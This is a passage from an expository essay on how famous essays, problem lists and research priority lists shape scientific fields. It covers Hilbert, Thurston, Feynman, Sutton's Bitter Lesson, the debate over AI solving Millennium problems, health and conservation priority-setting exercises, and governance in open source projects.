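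New tools can narrow a field in a similar way. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analyzed 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a range of topics about 5 percent narrower and 22 percent less engagement by scientists with one another's work.

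Ambitious or well-funded scientists may have adopted AI first, which could partly explain the individual advantages. The narrowing is easier to attribute to the tools themselves, since research that used AI tended to cluster where data were plentiful. Each scientist may have good reason to work where the tools perform best, even if subjects with little data end up neglected.

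## Histories of influential essays and problem lists

Mathematics, nanotechnology and AI research all have famous texts that supposedly set their agendas. Each text may have caused later work, predicted it or given it a name. A case history can go beyond publication records by tracing what particular people had read, who had advised them and when they changed direction.

### Hilbert's 23 problems

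In August 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert lectured on the future of mathematics at an international congress in Paris. He had asked his friends Hermann Minkowski and Adolf Hurwitz what to talk about. According to the historian Jeremy Gray, Minkowski urged him to describe the problems that mathematicians should turn to next, because people might still discuss such a speech decades later. Hilbert had time for only ten problems in Paris, but the published version contained 23.

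Hilbert thought that a branch of science stays alive as long as it has plenty of problems, as Plus' *The Hilbert challenge* (2004) recounts. He wanted the problems to be clear, and hard enough to be tempting without being hopeless. Clarity let strangers work on the same question without consulting him, and let everyone recognize an answer. His third problem, for example, was whether one can always cut a flat-faced solid into pieces and reassemble them into any other flat-faced solid of the same volume. Hilbert's student Max Dehn proved that this is not always possible. A Mathematical Association of America book review notes that Dehn's solution came before the official publication of Hilbert's lecture. The review also describes Hilbert as restrained in suggesting that his students work on the problems, so his formal power as a supervisor probably explains little of the list's influence.

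A precise question could be useful even when it rested on a wrong assumption. In his tenth problem, Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. The equation *x*² − 2*y*² = 1 has one, for instance, with *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, while *x*² − 2*y*² = 3 has none. Hilbert assumed that such a procedure existed. Nobody could prove otherwise until logicians defined exactly what a procedure is, which they did in the 1930s, mainly to answer a related question about logic. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. The result opened areas of research that are still active, according to Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked So the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run*.

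Other problems were too vague for anyone to say when they had been solved. In the sixth, Hilbert called for axioms for the parts of physics that rely on mathematics, and in the 23rd, simply for further development of the calculus of variations, the study of which curves or shapes make some quantity as small or as large as possible. The same Scientific American article defends this vagueness because mathematicians sometimes had to work out what the right question was. But almost any later progress in these areas would fit such broad requests, so that progress is weak evidence of Hilbert's influence.

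Some of the problems were also well known before 1900. Georg Cantor had posed the first, about the sizes of infinite sets, in 1878. Hilbert added prestige to these problems. The historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness writes in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* that even a partial solution brought its author considerable prestige, and that studying the problems became a speciality in the Soviet Union. That speciality is fairly good evidence that the list directed people's work. But the prestige also gave mathematicians a reason to present results as progress on a Hilbert problem even if they would have pursued them anyway.

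Hilbert's list seems to have prompted a lot of work on particular problems without determining where most of mathematics went. *The Sayings of the Fathers—And Several Mothers*, a book review, quotes two mathematicians on its influence. Michael Atiyah thought that Hilbert's own work had much more influence than his problems, and Vladimir Arnold thought that Henri Poincaré and Hermann Weyl had influenced the subject more deeply. Topology, which Poincaré was developing in the 1890s, barely figured on the list but became one of the twentieth century's central subjects. So did functional analysis, which Hilbert helped to create soon after the lecture. Even the second problem, on whether arithmetic is free of contradictions, owed much of its later importance to a research program that Hilbert built around it in the 1920s. Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 were a response to that program.

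### The field Thurston emptied and the field he filled

A leader can also drive people away from a subject by being too good at it. The American mathematician William Thurston recalled in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that he began his career with foliations, which divide a space into layers that fit together smoothly, like the pages of a closed book. The subject was popular when he took it up as a graduate student. According to *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020), he published a short first note in 1972 and three papers of breakthrough results in 1974, and he was proving theorems faster than he could write them up.

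Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the study of foliations. Several told Thurston that they were giving or receiving advice to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out", and they meant it as a compliment. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and Thurston soon moved on too.

Thurston did not believe that the good problems had run out, and *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) supports him. Thurston's 1976 paper, which supposedly ended research in the field, called for further work using more geometrical methods than his own. Gaël Meigniez has since found unexpected new results by returning to Thurston's ideas.

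Thurston offered two explanations for the exodus. His papers assumed background knowledge that few readers had, so newcomers struggled to learn the proofs. He had also thought other mathematicians wanted answers, when they mainly wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for their own theorems.

The second explanation resembles models in which competition for credit keeps people out of a crowded direction, except that here one person made the field feel crowded. A student who expected Thurston to solve every good problem first had a sensible reason to stay out. But students who accepted the advice without examining the subject may have been herding, since more work remained than the advice suggested. It is unclear from Thurston's account how many students were in each group.

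Thurston conjectured that every three-dimensional manifold, a space that looks like ordinary three-dimensional space near each point, can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries. Topologists had been moving in another direction for thirty years, and it took them a while to see what the conjecture meant or why it mattered. Thurston proved it for a large class of cases but put most of his effort into explaining how he thought. He wrote notes for a graduate course and sent copies to anyone who asked, and eventually about 1,200 people were receiving a new installment every couple of months. Groups of mathematicians held seminars on the notes and sometimes spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

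Thurston also deliberately did not rush to publish everything he could prove, which left other people room to earn credit. Some of them found their own proofs of his theorem and developed useful ideas along the way. By 1994 the subject was thriving. Thurston predicted that a proof of the full conjecture would need a different approach from his, and Grigori Perelman found such a proof in 2002 and 2003.

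Few case histories come this close to a controlled comparison, because Thurston's work led mathematicians to leave foliation theory and later drew them into the study of three-manifolds. Still, the fields differed in other ways, Thurston was more famous by the time he entered the second, and the explanation for the different outcomes is his own. His influence on the second field is well documented. His geometrization conjecture went against the existing trend, so he was not just describing where topologists were already heading, and his course notes spread his ideas through a mailing list and seminars. "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) described this influence after it had taken place.

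Thurston thought that mathematicians follow fads because they like company. He wrote that they would probably prove more theorems if they spread out, but that most of them lose enthusiasm for a subject when no colleagues share it. A leader who makes a subject easier to enter therefore has a further advantage, because each newcomer gives the next one more company.

### Feynman's talk and the origins of nanotechnology

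On December 29, 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk at the California Institute of Technology called "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He imagined arranging individual atoms, storing text in tiny volumes of matter and building billions of miniature factories. People now often describe the talk as the beginning of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. President Clinton referred to the talk in 2000 when he announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research program.

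In *Apostolic Succession* (2005), the anthropologist Chris Toumey used three breakthroughs to test whether the talk had started the field. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer invented the scanning tunneling microscope, which uses a tiny electric current to form images of individual atoms, and applied for a patent in 1980. Binnig, Calvin Quate and Christoph Gerber followed in 1986 with the atomic force microscope, which works on more kinds of material. Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used a tunneling microscope to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms and published the result in 1990.

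Toumey found three citations of Feynman's talk in scientific journals in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. One of the seven citing articles dismissed the idea of storing information in single atoms as "completely vacuous so far as the real world is concerned." The talk did not receive ten citations in a single year until 1992, after all three breakthroughs. Toumey's figures imply a total of about 340 citations by late 2004, so about 2 percent came in the first two decades.

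The talk could have had many readers despite its few citations, because *Popular Science* and other magazines had run versions of it in 1960. So Toumey also wrote to the scientists. Rohrer replied that neither he nor Binnig had heard of the talk until their microscope was widely accepted, and Binnig said he had never read it. Quate said nothing in the atomic force microscope came from Feynman. Four other leading researchers in the field told Toumey the talk had not influenced their work.

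Eigler is the most interesting case because he had read the talk years before he moved any atoms, yet said that it had no effect on the technical side of his work. The dates alone are therefore not enough to show that Feynman influenced him. Eigler said he went back to the talk only after his success, and he enjoyed finding that he had achieved what Feynman described. "We all like to feel close to the gods," he said in the Kavli Foundation's *Feynman's Vision*.

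Feynman did have some influence, mostly through K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularized nanotechnology. Drexler was already forming his own ideas when he saw the talk mentioned in a 1979 magazine article. He cited the talk in the first sentence of a 1981 paper on building with molecules, and the biochemist Carl Pabo told Toumey that this paper was a key motivation for his thinking about protein design. Feynman's part in influencing Pabo is uncertain, however. Toumey is less convincing when he links the chemist Richard Smalley's Nobel Prize to Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Smalley credited the book with interesting him in nanotechnology, but his prize was for helping to discover ball-shaped carbon molecules in 1985, before the book was published.

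Toumey concluded that nanotechnology began largely without Feynman and that its proponents adopted him as a founder later, perhaps because a new science needed an authoritative origin story. Drexler and others revived interest in Feynman's talk, two publications reprinted it in 1992, and its citations rose. The word "nanotechnology" also changed how researchers described existing work. Drexler complained that specialists had relabelled their ordinary small-scale research to share in the excitement, and Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard said his group had avoided the word until its popularity left them little choice but to use it.

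These recollections may be incomplete, because scientists can forget early influences or prefer not to share credit. Toumey asked about three instruments, so he may also have missed people whom the talk had merely encouraged. George Whitesides, a chemist at Harvard, told him that Feynman's enthusiasm had made small-scale science more respectable, especially in physics. Feynman foresaw an important field and eventually gave it a history to be proud of, but the early citations, the patents and the inventors' replies all give little sign that he caused the work that made it possible.

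### Sutton's lesson and the turn to scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. If that cost halves every two years, a given budget buys less than three times as much computation after three years, but 32 times as much after ten. A researcher with a three-year project therefore has good reason to build in human expertise, which helps at once. Over a longer period, the expertise stops adding much and can get in the way, while others succeed by using search or learning on a much larger scale.

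Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Many chess programmers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and were dismayed when a program using massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go followed a similar course about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later did better while relying even less on human knowledge.

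All of these changes had happened before Sutton published the essay in March 2019, and some of the researchers at leading companies who took scaling furthest were already betting on it. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that while at OpenAI he had written an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" with basically the same argument. He dates the idea to 2017, but also remembers that the language model GPT-1 had just come out, which would put the document in 2018. This is Amodei's own recollection, though the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) also judges that he did not invent the position afterwards.

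Sutton's essay may still have persuaded others, or given researchers who favored scale a way to win arguments. Its clearest use has been as a label, which many people presumably repeat without looking up the essay. In *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, the mathematician and blogger John Cook (2025) describes finding the phrase in an article that called the model Grok 3 another win for the bitter lesson. He was unsure what the lesson was, so he followed a link to an earlier article that had used the phrase about GPT-4, and from there to Sutton's original.

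Knowing the lesson does not necessarily change what researchers do, either. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) describes his group at Cambridge, which tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people find proofs. Large language models can now prove interesting theorems without those insights, and Gowers says that the group has had to accept the bitter lesson. Its members had always known that this might happen, but pursued the human-centered approach anyway. He still considers it valuable for understanding how people think, although Sutton did not measure success that way.

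"The Bitter Lesson" has held up well as a forecast. Its historical argument is weaker because Sutton picked four areas where general methods that relied on computation succeeded. A fairer test would also count the general methods that researchers scaled up without success and the cases where built-in knowledge continued to help. Even his vision example is mixed, since he acknowledges that the successful networks have some assumptions about images built in.

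### Manifestos that nobody remembers

The same problem affects case histories in general, because historians write about famous texts, and texts often become famous because the work they recommended succeeded. Suppose 500 scientists each publish an essay urging their field in a different direction, and 5 percent of those directions flourish for unrelated reasons. Historians will then have 25 apparently visionary essays. They could tell a plausible story about each, but without studying the other 475 they could not say how often an essay has any effect.

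In 1983 Feynman gave a second talk on miniature machines, which he described as a return to "Plenty of Room". It was published ten years later, and Toumey found only two citations of it. Feynman was by then far more famous than in 1959, and the subject was the same, so fame and a good idea were evidently not enough to make the talk influential. But by 1993 nanotechnology researchers already had a founding talk and little need for another.

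Detailed cases still help show how influence travels. Thurston's mailing list and Pabo's reply to Toumey reveal routes that would never appear in a graph of publications. Learning how typical those routes are would require a set of texts chosen before anybody knew which would succeed. Follow-ups of the priority lists that groups compile come closer to that.

### Famous problems as AI benchmarks

Outsiders can use a precise problem as a test because anyone can tell when it has been solved. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute marked the centenary of Hilbert's lecture with seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Its AI took 88 hours to produce the solution, according to *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), an interview in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊.

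Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to companies using such problems as benchmarks. Terence Tao published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that solving them was "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to mark progress because it required new ideas. Other mathematicians then studied and simplified those ideas, sometimes until undergraduates could learn them. The signatories feared that much of this work would never happen if companies rushed to announce solutions and moved on to the next problem. They also feared that students would lose problems they had used for training.

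Stanislav Smirnov, one of the signatories, told China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) that friends had compared mathematicians to laborers complaining about excavators. He replied that the dig was archaeological, and that an excavator would be faster but might destroy what the laborers would have preserved.

Henry Cohn, in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), adds a practical reason to care about understanding, arguing that people who lack it cannot work out which questions they need answered. They therefore cannot keep the useful answers and dispense with the rest. Against this, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood. Thurston had observed the same habit in 1994, noting that people sometimes want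 a result only so that they can quote it.

The best reply comes from Gowers, a Fields medalist who did not sign the declaration. He agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes. He found that repeatedly taking differences of successive *n*th powers always ends in a constant, which helped him years later when he studied polynomials. But he denies that understanding is every mathematician's primary goal. Some mainly want to understand and treat problems as a means to that, while others mainly want to solve problems and treat understanding as the means. Gowers counts himself among those whose temperament the declaration seemed to describe as wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and did not sign either, most loves solving hard problems and being the first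 to do it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

Gowers is right that the signatories described one attitude as if everybody shared it, but his reply does little to weaken their point about benchmarks. Even a mathematician who cared only about solutions used to have to understand something new to solve a problem, so a solution was good evidence of new understanding. A solution found by an AI system is much weaker evidence.

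Mathematicians measured success by solved problems long before AI companies did. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) points out that mathematicians themselves chose the Millennium problems and attached prizes to them. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Lior Pachter (2026) doubts that the profession's own goals were aligned with understanding, arguing that it has not nurtured students and ideas as carefully as the signatories say. Thurston had complained in an essay that the emphasis on credit for theorems was holding mathematics back, and Collas (2026) quotes that essay in the current debate.

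By September 16 the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts, agreed that mathematics is about understanding but thought the medalists had wasted an opportunity to use their standing to press for changes in how universities and journals reward mathematicians. Doğan argued that those institutions had rewarded output for decades before machines became so good at producing it.

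## What became of published priority lists

David Hilbert chose his 23 problems himself, but modern priority lists more often come from groups that gather questions from many people and vote on them. The people who compile these lists seldom plan to follow up on them. *Research prioritisation in preparedness for and response to outbreaks of high-consequence pathogens* reviewed 125 publications that set priorities for research on dangerous outbreaks, and only eight included plans to check progress.

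### How a group compiles a list

The James Lind Alliance, a British organization founded in 2003, helps patients, carers and clinicians choose about ten research priorities for a condition. *Updating unanswered questions for stillbirth research* (Heazell, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example. The organizers asked bereaved families and professionals what questions research should answer, and 525 people submitted 1,261. The organizers added 24 more from clinical guidelines, discarded irrelevant ones and merged the rest into 89. Literature searches showed that earlier research had already answered ten of the 89.

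In a second survey, 441 people each chose up to ten of the remaining 79 questions. More than three-quarters of the respondents had personal experience of stillbirth, so a simple total would have given professionals little say. The organizers therefore counted each group's votes separately and kept the 26 questions that at least a fifth of each group had chosen. Fifteen people with personal experience and 15 professionals then ranked those questions at a workshop and settled on 12 priorities.

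Survey respondents could not see how others had voted, much as Banerjee recommended for preventing herding. The workshops give up some of that independence. According to *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015), facilitators remind participants of the earlier vote's results and start each round of discussion from the combined ranking of the last. Discussion brings out reasons that a vote doesn't show, but some people speak more readily than others. *Evaluation of the Cochrane Consumers and Communication Group’s systematic review priority-setting project* (Synnot, Tong and colleagues, 2020) found that five of the 25 people who gave feedback on a similar workshop thought quieter participants might not have had a chance to contribute.

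Other groups rely on experts. In the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method, experts submit ideas and then score them against agreed criteria. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* reports that the first 50 exercises to use the method drew about 10,000 ideas, of which 4,282 remained after some were merged and others dropped. An average of 48 people scored the ideas in each exercise.

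Merging questions keeps a list short but makes the questions broader. In *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, Sloane, Waterfield and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this as a limitation of their own exercise, one of more than 200 the Alliance has supported. Their fourth priority is how emergency staff can improve the care of serious injuries in children, which could cover almost any study of childhood trauma.

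The choice of participants also affects the result. In the same exercise, professionals gave a high rank to a question about caring for children with darker skin, but patients and parents ranked it lower. Only 13 of the 144 patients, parents and carers who voted were from an ethnic group other than white. When the organizers looked separately at everyone who did not identify as white, the question came fifth. They told the workshop this, but the question did not make the final ten.

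### The 100 conservation questions

In 2008 a workshop of conservation scientists and practitioners, mostly from institutions in western Europe and North America, agreed on 100 questions whose answers would do the most for biodiversity, and published the list in 2009. Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, found that it had been cited 229 times by July 2016, including 70 times to justify research on a listed topic. Those 70 citations are the clearest sign that researchers found the list useful, but researchers write their justifications after choosing a topic, so some may have cited the list to support work they had already planned.

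Jucker and colleagues also asked which questions still needed attention. They recruited 222 conservation scientists and practitioners, who each rated ten randomly selected questions for relevance. They measured research effort by counting review articles published since 2009, reasoning that a topic needs a substantial body of research before anyone reviews it. They estimated an average of 53 reviews per question.

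Relevance and effort had a correlation of only 0.29, so relevance accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in effort. Jucker and colleagues called a question a knowledge gap if it had above-median relevance and below-median effort, and they found 21.

That number is less striking than it sounds, because about 25 of the 100 questions would meet the definition by chance if relevance and effort were unrelated, and about 20 typically would with a correlation of 0.29. The subjects of the gaps are more informative. Many concerned freshwater ecosystems, how societies shape people's relationship with nature, or the effects of conservation measures. In the preceding five years, researchers had published 72 percent more on marine biodiversity than on freshwater biodiversity.

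The relevance ratings are also problematic because respondents tended to give higher ratings to questions they knew more about. Questions about new technology, such as nanotechnology and genetically modified organisms, were the least familiar and received the lowest ratings. Jucker and colleagues doubted that technology had so little to offer, since conservationists were already adopting drones and DNA sampling.

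Research on a topic makes more people familiar with it, and this familiarity bias could lead them to rate a crowded topic as more relevant than a neglected one. Even the weak correlation between relevance and effort may therefore have arisen partly because effort raised the ratings. Jucker and colleagues recognized this possibility but could not test it. A similar bias may affect experts when they draw up a priority list. *Determining Research Priorities for Astronomy Using Machine Learning* (2022) suggests that astronomers' 2010 survey of priorities for the coming decade emphasized established research and may have given too little weight to new, growing topics.

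None of this shows whether the conservation list changed what anyone worked on. Suppose that listed questions had averaged 20 reviews in the decade before publication and 53 in the decade after. If the average for similar unlisted questions had also risen from 20 to 53, the list probably made no difference, but if it had risen only to 30, the list might have made a large one. Jucker and colleagues were looking for gaps rather than measuring the list's effect, so they had neither the earlier counts nor unlisted questions for comparison. The most useful comparison would be with questions that narrowly missed a place on the list, since the voters thought them almost as important.

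### What patients want and what researchers study

The James Lind Alliance began partly because a study published in 2000 found that researchers studying knee arthritis mostly tested drugs, while patients and clinicians were more interested in physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping. Crowe and colleagues later looked for the same mismatch in the priorities from the Alliance's first 14 exercises. They compared the 126 treatments in those priorities with the treatments in random samples of clinical trials that recruited in the United Kingdom.

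Drugs, including vaccines, made up 18 percent of the treatments in the priorities, 37 percent of those in non-commercial trials and 86 percent of those in commercial trials. A broad category that includes exercise, psychological therapy, diet and education made up 59 percent of the treatments in the priorities but less than 3 percent in commercial trials.

Some of this gap may come from the choice of conditions. The trials covered all of medicine, including subjects where drugs are especially important, while the priorities covered 14 conditions such as tinnitus, eczema and pressure ulcers. However, the earlier study compared priorities and research within a single condition and still found a mismatch. Many of the trials began before the lists came out, so the figures do not show that researchers ignored the lists.

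For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 exercises to find out how researchers had responded. They heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority or dropped a topic because it was missing from a list. Researchers tended to cite a top ten to strengthen the case for a study they already had in mind. Some said the list had given them the confidence to keep applying for a grant. Other interviewees worried that researchers would make a favorite idea fit a broadly worded priority.

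One would expect this if researchers were mainly relabelling their work. The sample was small, and only three of the interviewees were outside researchers who had used a list. But Crowe had helped to establish the Alliance and Staley had worked on several of its exercises, so they had little reason to play down its success. In *More than a Top 10* (2019), their longer report on the same interviews, they warned that funders as well as researchers may use the priorities to legitimize existing plans.

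The Alliance's work on asthma is at least one plausible exception. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a British group of respiratory researchers, said that without it nobody would have identified breathing exercises as a subject with so much support. Crowe and colleagues report that a randomized trial of breathing exercises received funding as a result. If Holgate was right, patients drew attention to a research direction that researchers would otherwise have missed.

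Even a group that controls its own publications can struggle to act on a priority list. Cochrane is an international network that produces systematic reviews, which assess all the available studies on a question. In 2015 and 2016, its Consumers and Communication Group surveyed 151 people and held a workshop for 28, then selected five topics for reviews. More than three years later, Synnot and colleagues found that every topic had a published protocol (a plan for the review), but none had a published review. Authors had submitted two reviews, and the editors had rejected one.

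The group had given the review authors extra editorial help and found money for two of the reviews, but they worked largely in unfunded time. By contrast, Cochrane expected to finish its priority reviews on COVID-19 within six weeks to six months. Synnot and colleagues knew of no outside funder that had adopted the list, although an Australian state health department copied the method. Because they belonged to the team they were evaluating, their report of a lack of finished reviews is more convincing than their favorable judgments of the process.

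### Looking for a change after publication

A national list from Iran allows a before-and-after comparison. The health ministry and 40 medical universities set research priorities for 2009 to 2013. *Iran’s research prioritization* (Fakhri, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) checked them against 5,049 registered clinical trials. It used shares of all trials in a field, so growth in Iranian research as a whole could not make the list look effective.

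| Topic | Share of the field's trials, 2004–2008 | Share, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten priorities in communicable disease | 62.5% | 56.4% |
| Hospital infections | 9.4% | 23.0% |
| Antimicrobial resistance | 3.1% | 13.2% |
| Hepatitis | 14.0% | 3.7% |
| Leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease | 18.8% | 2.9% |
| All ten priorities in non-communicable disease | 32.6% | 32.8% |

The priorities as a whole showed no increase, although an evaluator who looked only at hospital infections and antimicrobial resistance might have called the list a success. The fall recorded for communicable disease could be due to chance, since the earlier period had only 64 trials in that field. The ministry also did not publish the final list until 2010. The registry opened in 2008, so it includes earlier trials only if researchers registered them late. These flaws might hide a small effect, but a large one would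 probably still have appeared.

Fakhri and colleagues blamed the broad topics and the lack of a plan for turning them into research. The list for non-communicable diseases included "cancer" and "diabetes", which gave researchers little guidance on what to study next. Tobacco use ranked fourth, yet only five of the 4,024 trials on non-communicable diseases that began in the second period dealt with it.

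Broad priorities also make a list look more successful than it was. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, compared 452 research grants, worth £113 million, with 23 priorities for childhood cancer. Every grant matched at least one priority. But 365 matched the first, which was to find more effective and kinder treatments, and childhood cancer researchers would surely have worked on that without a list. Five priorities had no matching grants. One of these, which children had ranked first, was to make hospital stays better, for example with better food and toys.

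The grants date from January 2020 onwards, but the children's cancer charity CCLG says in *Mapping funding of childhood cancer research priorities* that it shared the priorities in 2022, so some of the matching grants came before the list. The data still allow a rough version of the comparison with near misses, the priorities ranked just below the official top ten. Priorities 8 to 10 had 25 matches with grants, and priorities 11 to 13 had 19, of which 16 were for a question about side effects. Matches do not drop suddenly below tenth place, but the numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from being in the top ten.

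Percentages from other fields are hard to interpret for the same reason. Of 605 papers on sea turtles from 2014 and 2015, 59 percent addressed one of 20 questions that researchers had agreed on in 2010, according to *Are we working towards global research priorities for management and conservation of sea turtles?* *Mapping the gap* reports that only 24 percent of emergency care research in South Africa's Western Cape addressed the region's agreed priorities. The turtle list may have had more influence, or its questions may have covered more of what researchers were already doing.

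Repeating the same survey would help show whether published priorities gain funding. Bish and colleagues describe two surveys of palliative care research that the charity Marie Curie carried out. The second, in 2023, found that some of the top 11 priorities had gained funding since the first. But the highest priority, care outside working hours, ranked only ninth of the 11 in direct funding.

### Which lists people acted on

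Madeline Tatum's dissertation *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research* examined 525 of the Alliance's priorities and found that 17 percent had led to funded research. Counting other follow-on work, such as a funder's brief inviting proposals, the figure is 45 percent. Without a set of unlisted questions for comparison, it is unclear how much of this would have happened anyway.

Priorities were more likely to lead to funded research when they were clear enough for researchers to start on right away, specifying a group of patients, a treatment, an alternative to compare it with and an outcome. An example would be whether exercise relieves pain better than tablets in people with knee arthritis. Higher-ranked priorities also did better, perhaps because the ranking was influential or because the questions were important. But questions worded this specifically suit clinical trials,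 which researchers already know how to run. A group that words every question this way may leave out problems that need other methods, including some that patients care about most.

A list also needs somebody to keep working on it after the vote. One of Staley and colleagues' interviewees had led exercises on both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection. The Eczema Society backed the eczema list, but no organization existed for cellulitis, and that list lost momentum because too few people were willing to keep promoting it. The developers of the Rust programming language try to avoid this problem by naming a person responsible for each of their project goals.

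The list with the best record came from a network of children's emergency departments in the United Kingdom and Ireland. The network published it in 2015, and Sloane and colleagues report that studies across several hospitals have since addressed most of it. The network that owned the list could also run the studies. But its members had chosen the questions without patients or parents, and Sloane and colleagues acknowledge that some members may have had their own research agendas. The list may therefore have partly described what members already intended to study, although agreeing on it could still have helped them work together on the same questions.

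Funders can influence researchers more directly. Several charities have invited proposals on their own priorities, and Parkinson's UK joined with Marie Curie and others to fund research on incontinence, which had appeared on more than one list. Such calls rely on formal power, so they are weak evidence that a list can persuade researchers by itself. They can also fail. One funder invited proposals on a priority without consulting anyone who had helped to choose it, and worded the call so badly that nobody could write a suitable proposal. Other calls drew few responses because researchers lacked the skills or interest, and some charities then held workshops to prepare researchers.

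When funders do follow a list closely, they may neglect topics outside it. Many agencies use lists of dangerous pathogens to decide what outbreak research to support. In *Consequences of Pathogen Lists*, Brett-Major, Racine and Kobinger (2019) accept that this helps companies and researchers concentrate on developing a particular drug or vaccine. They recommend also funding work that does not depend on any list, since the next outbreak may come from something nobody thought to include.

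## How open source projects set direction without employees

Open source projects write software that anyone may read, change and redistribute. Like the groups that compile priority lists in health and conservation, their leaders can recommend work but cannot order most contributors to do it. The projects are a useful comparison for decentralized research fields because contributors choose their own tasks and argue about them in public. Rejected code, the argument about it and the names of the people who decided usually stay online, whereas historians of science rarely see failed grant applications.

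Companies pay some open source contributors to work on software the companies depend on, and can tell them what to do. But an employer controls only its own staff, so a large project still has to coordinate people who have different bosses or none.

### Maintainers and forks

Anyone can write a change to an open source program, but only a maintainer can put it into the official version. Maintainers check proposed code, ask for corrections, and accept or reject the result. This formal power is mostly a power to refuse, because a maintainer can keep a feature out but cannot make anyone write a different one.

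Contributors who disagree with the maintainers can start a fork, a copy of the code that they develop independently. They do not need permission, because the software's license allows it. GCC, for example, is a widely used program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. In 1997, developers frustrated by its slow progress started a fork called EGCS. The fork did so well that the Free Software Foundation, which controlled GCC, made it the official version in 1999.

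A fork lets dissenters keep pursuing a rejected direction, as a few geologists did with continental drift. The possibility of a fork also gives maintainers a reason to listen to them. But copying the code does not transfer the project's users, reviewers or reputation, and most people want software that works with everyone else's. Forks therefore protect dissent best when many contributors already share it.

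### Leaders nobody elected

Maintainers are visible leaders, but Jo Freeman, an American feminist and political scientist, was more worried about hidden ones. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), she drew on her experience of women's liberation groups and argued that they had leaders even though many had rejected formal leadership on principle. Friends who talked between meetings settled matters that other members thought were still open. Newcomers could not find out how the group made decisions, and members could not vote out leaders they had never elected. Freeman wanted groups to assign specific tasks to specific people democratically, hold them to account, and rotate the tasks.

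Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* that small, informal groups were a deliberate alternative to hierarchy, and that trust among their members worked against elites. Formal roles also take time away from the group's work, because somebody has to write the rules, run the elections and settle disputes about both.

Freeman's argument applies well to informal intellectual leadership. Researchers cannot remove a colleague whose essays everybody reads, and a newcomer may take years to learn whose opinion counts. Levine's reply is more convincing for a group of ten friends, who can rely on trust, than for a field of a thousand strangers.

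### Debian's elected leaders

Debian, a free operating system built on Linux, began without formal rules about who was in charge. *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (O'Mahony and Ferraro, 2007) uses 48 interviews, 17,317 mailing list messages and 34 election platforms to trace how Debian's members governed themselves over 13 years. By the end of the period, Debian had more than 1,000 contributors in over 40 countries.

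In the first phase, from 1993 to 1997, the founder listened to contributors but had the final say. When he left in 1996, he chose his own successor. The new leader called himself president and began reorganizing the growing project, although contributors had never agreed to give him that authority. He later recalled that he had to lead where people would follow, or "they would just walk off". He proposed an elected board to share his authority, but several developers persuaded him to withdraw from the election.

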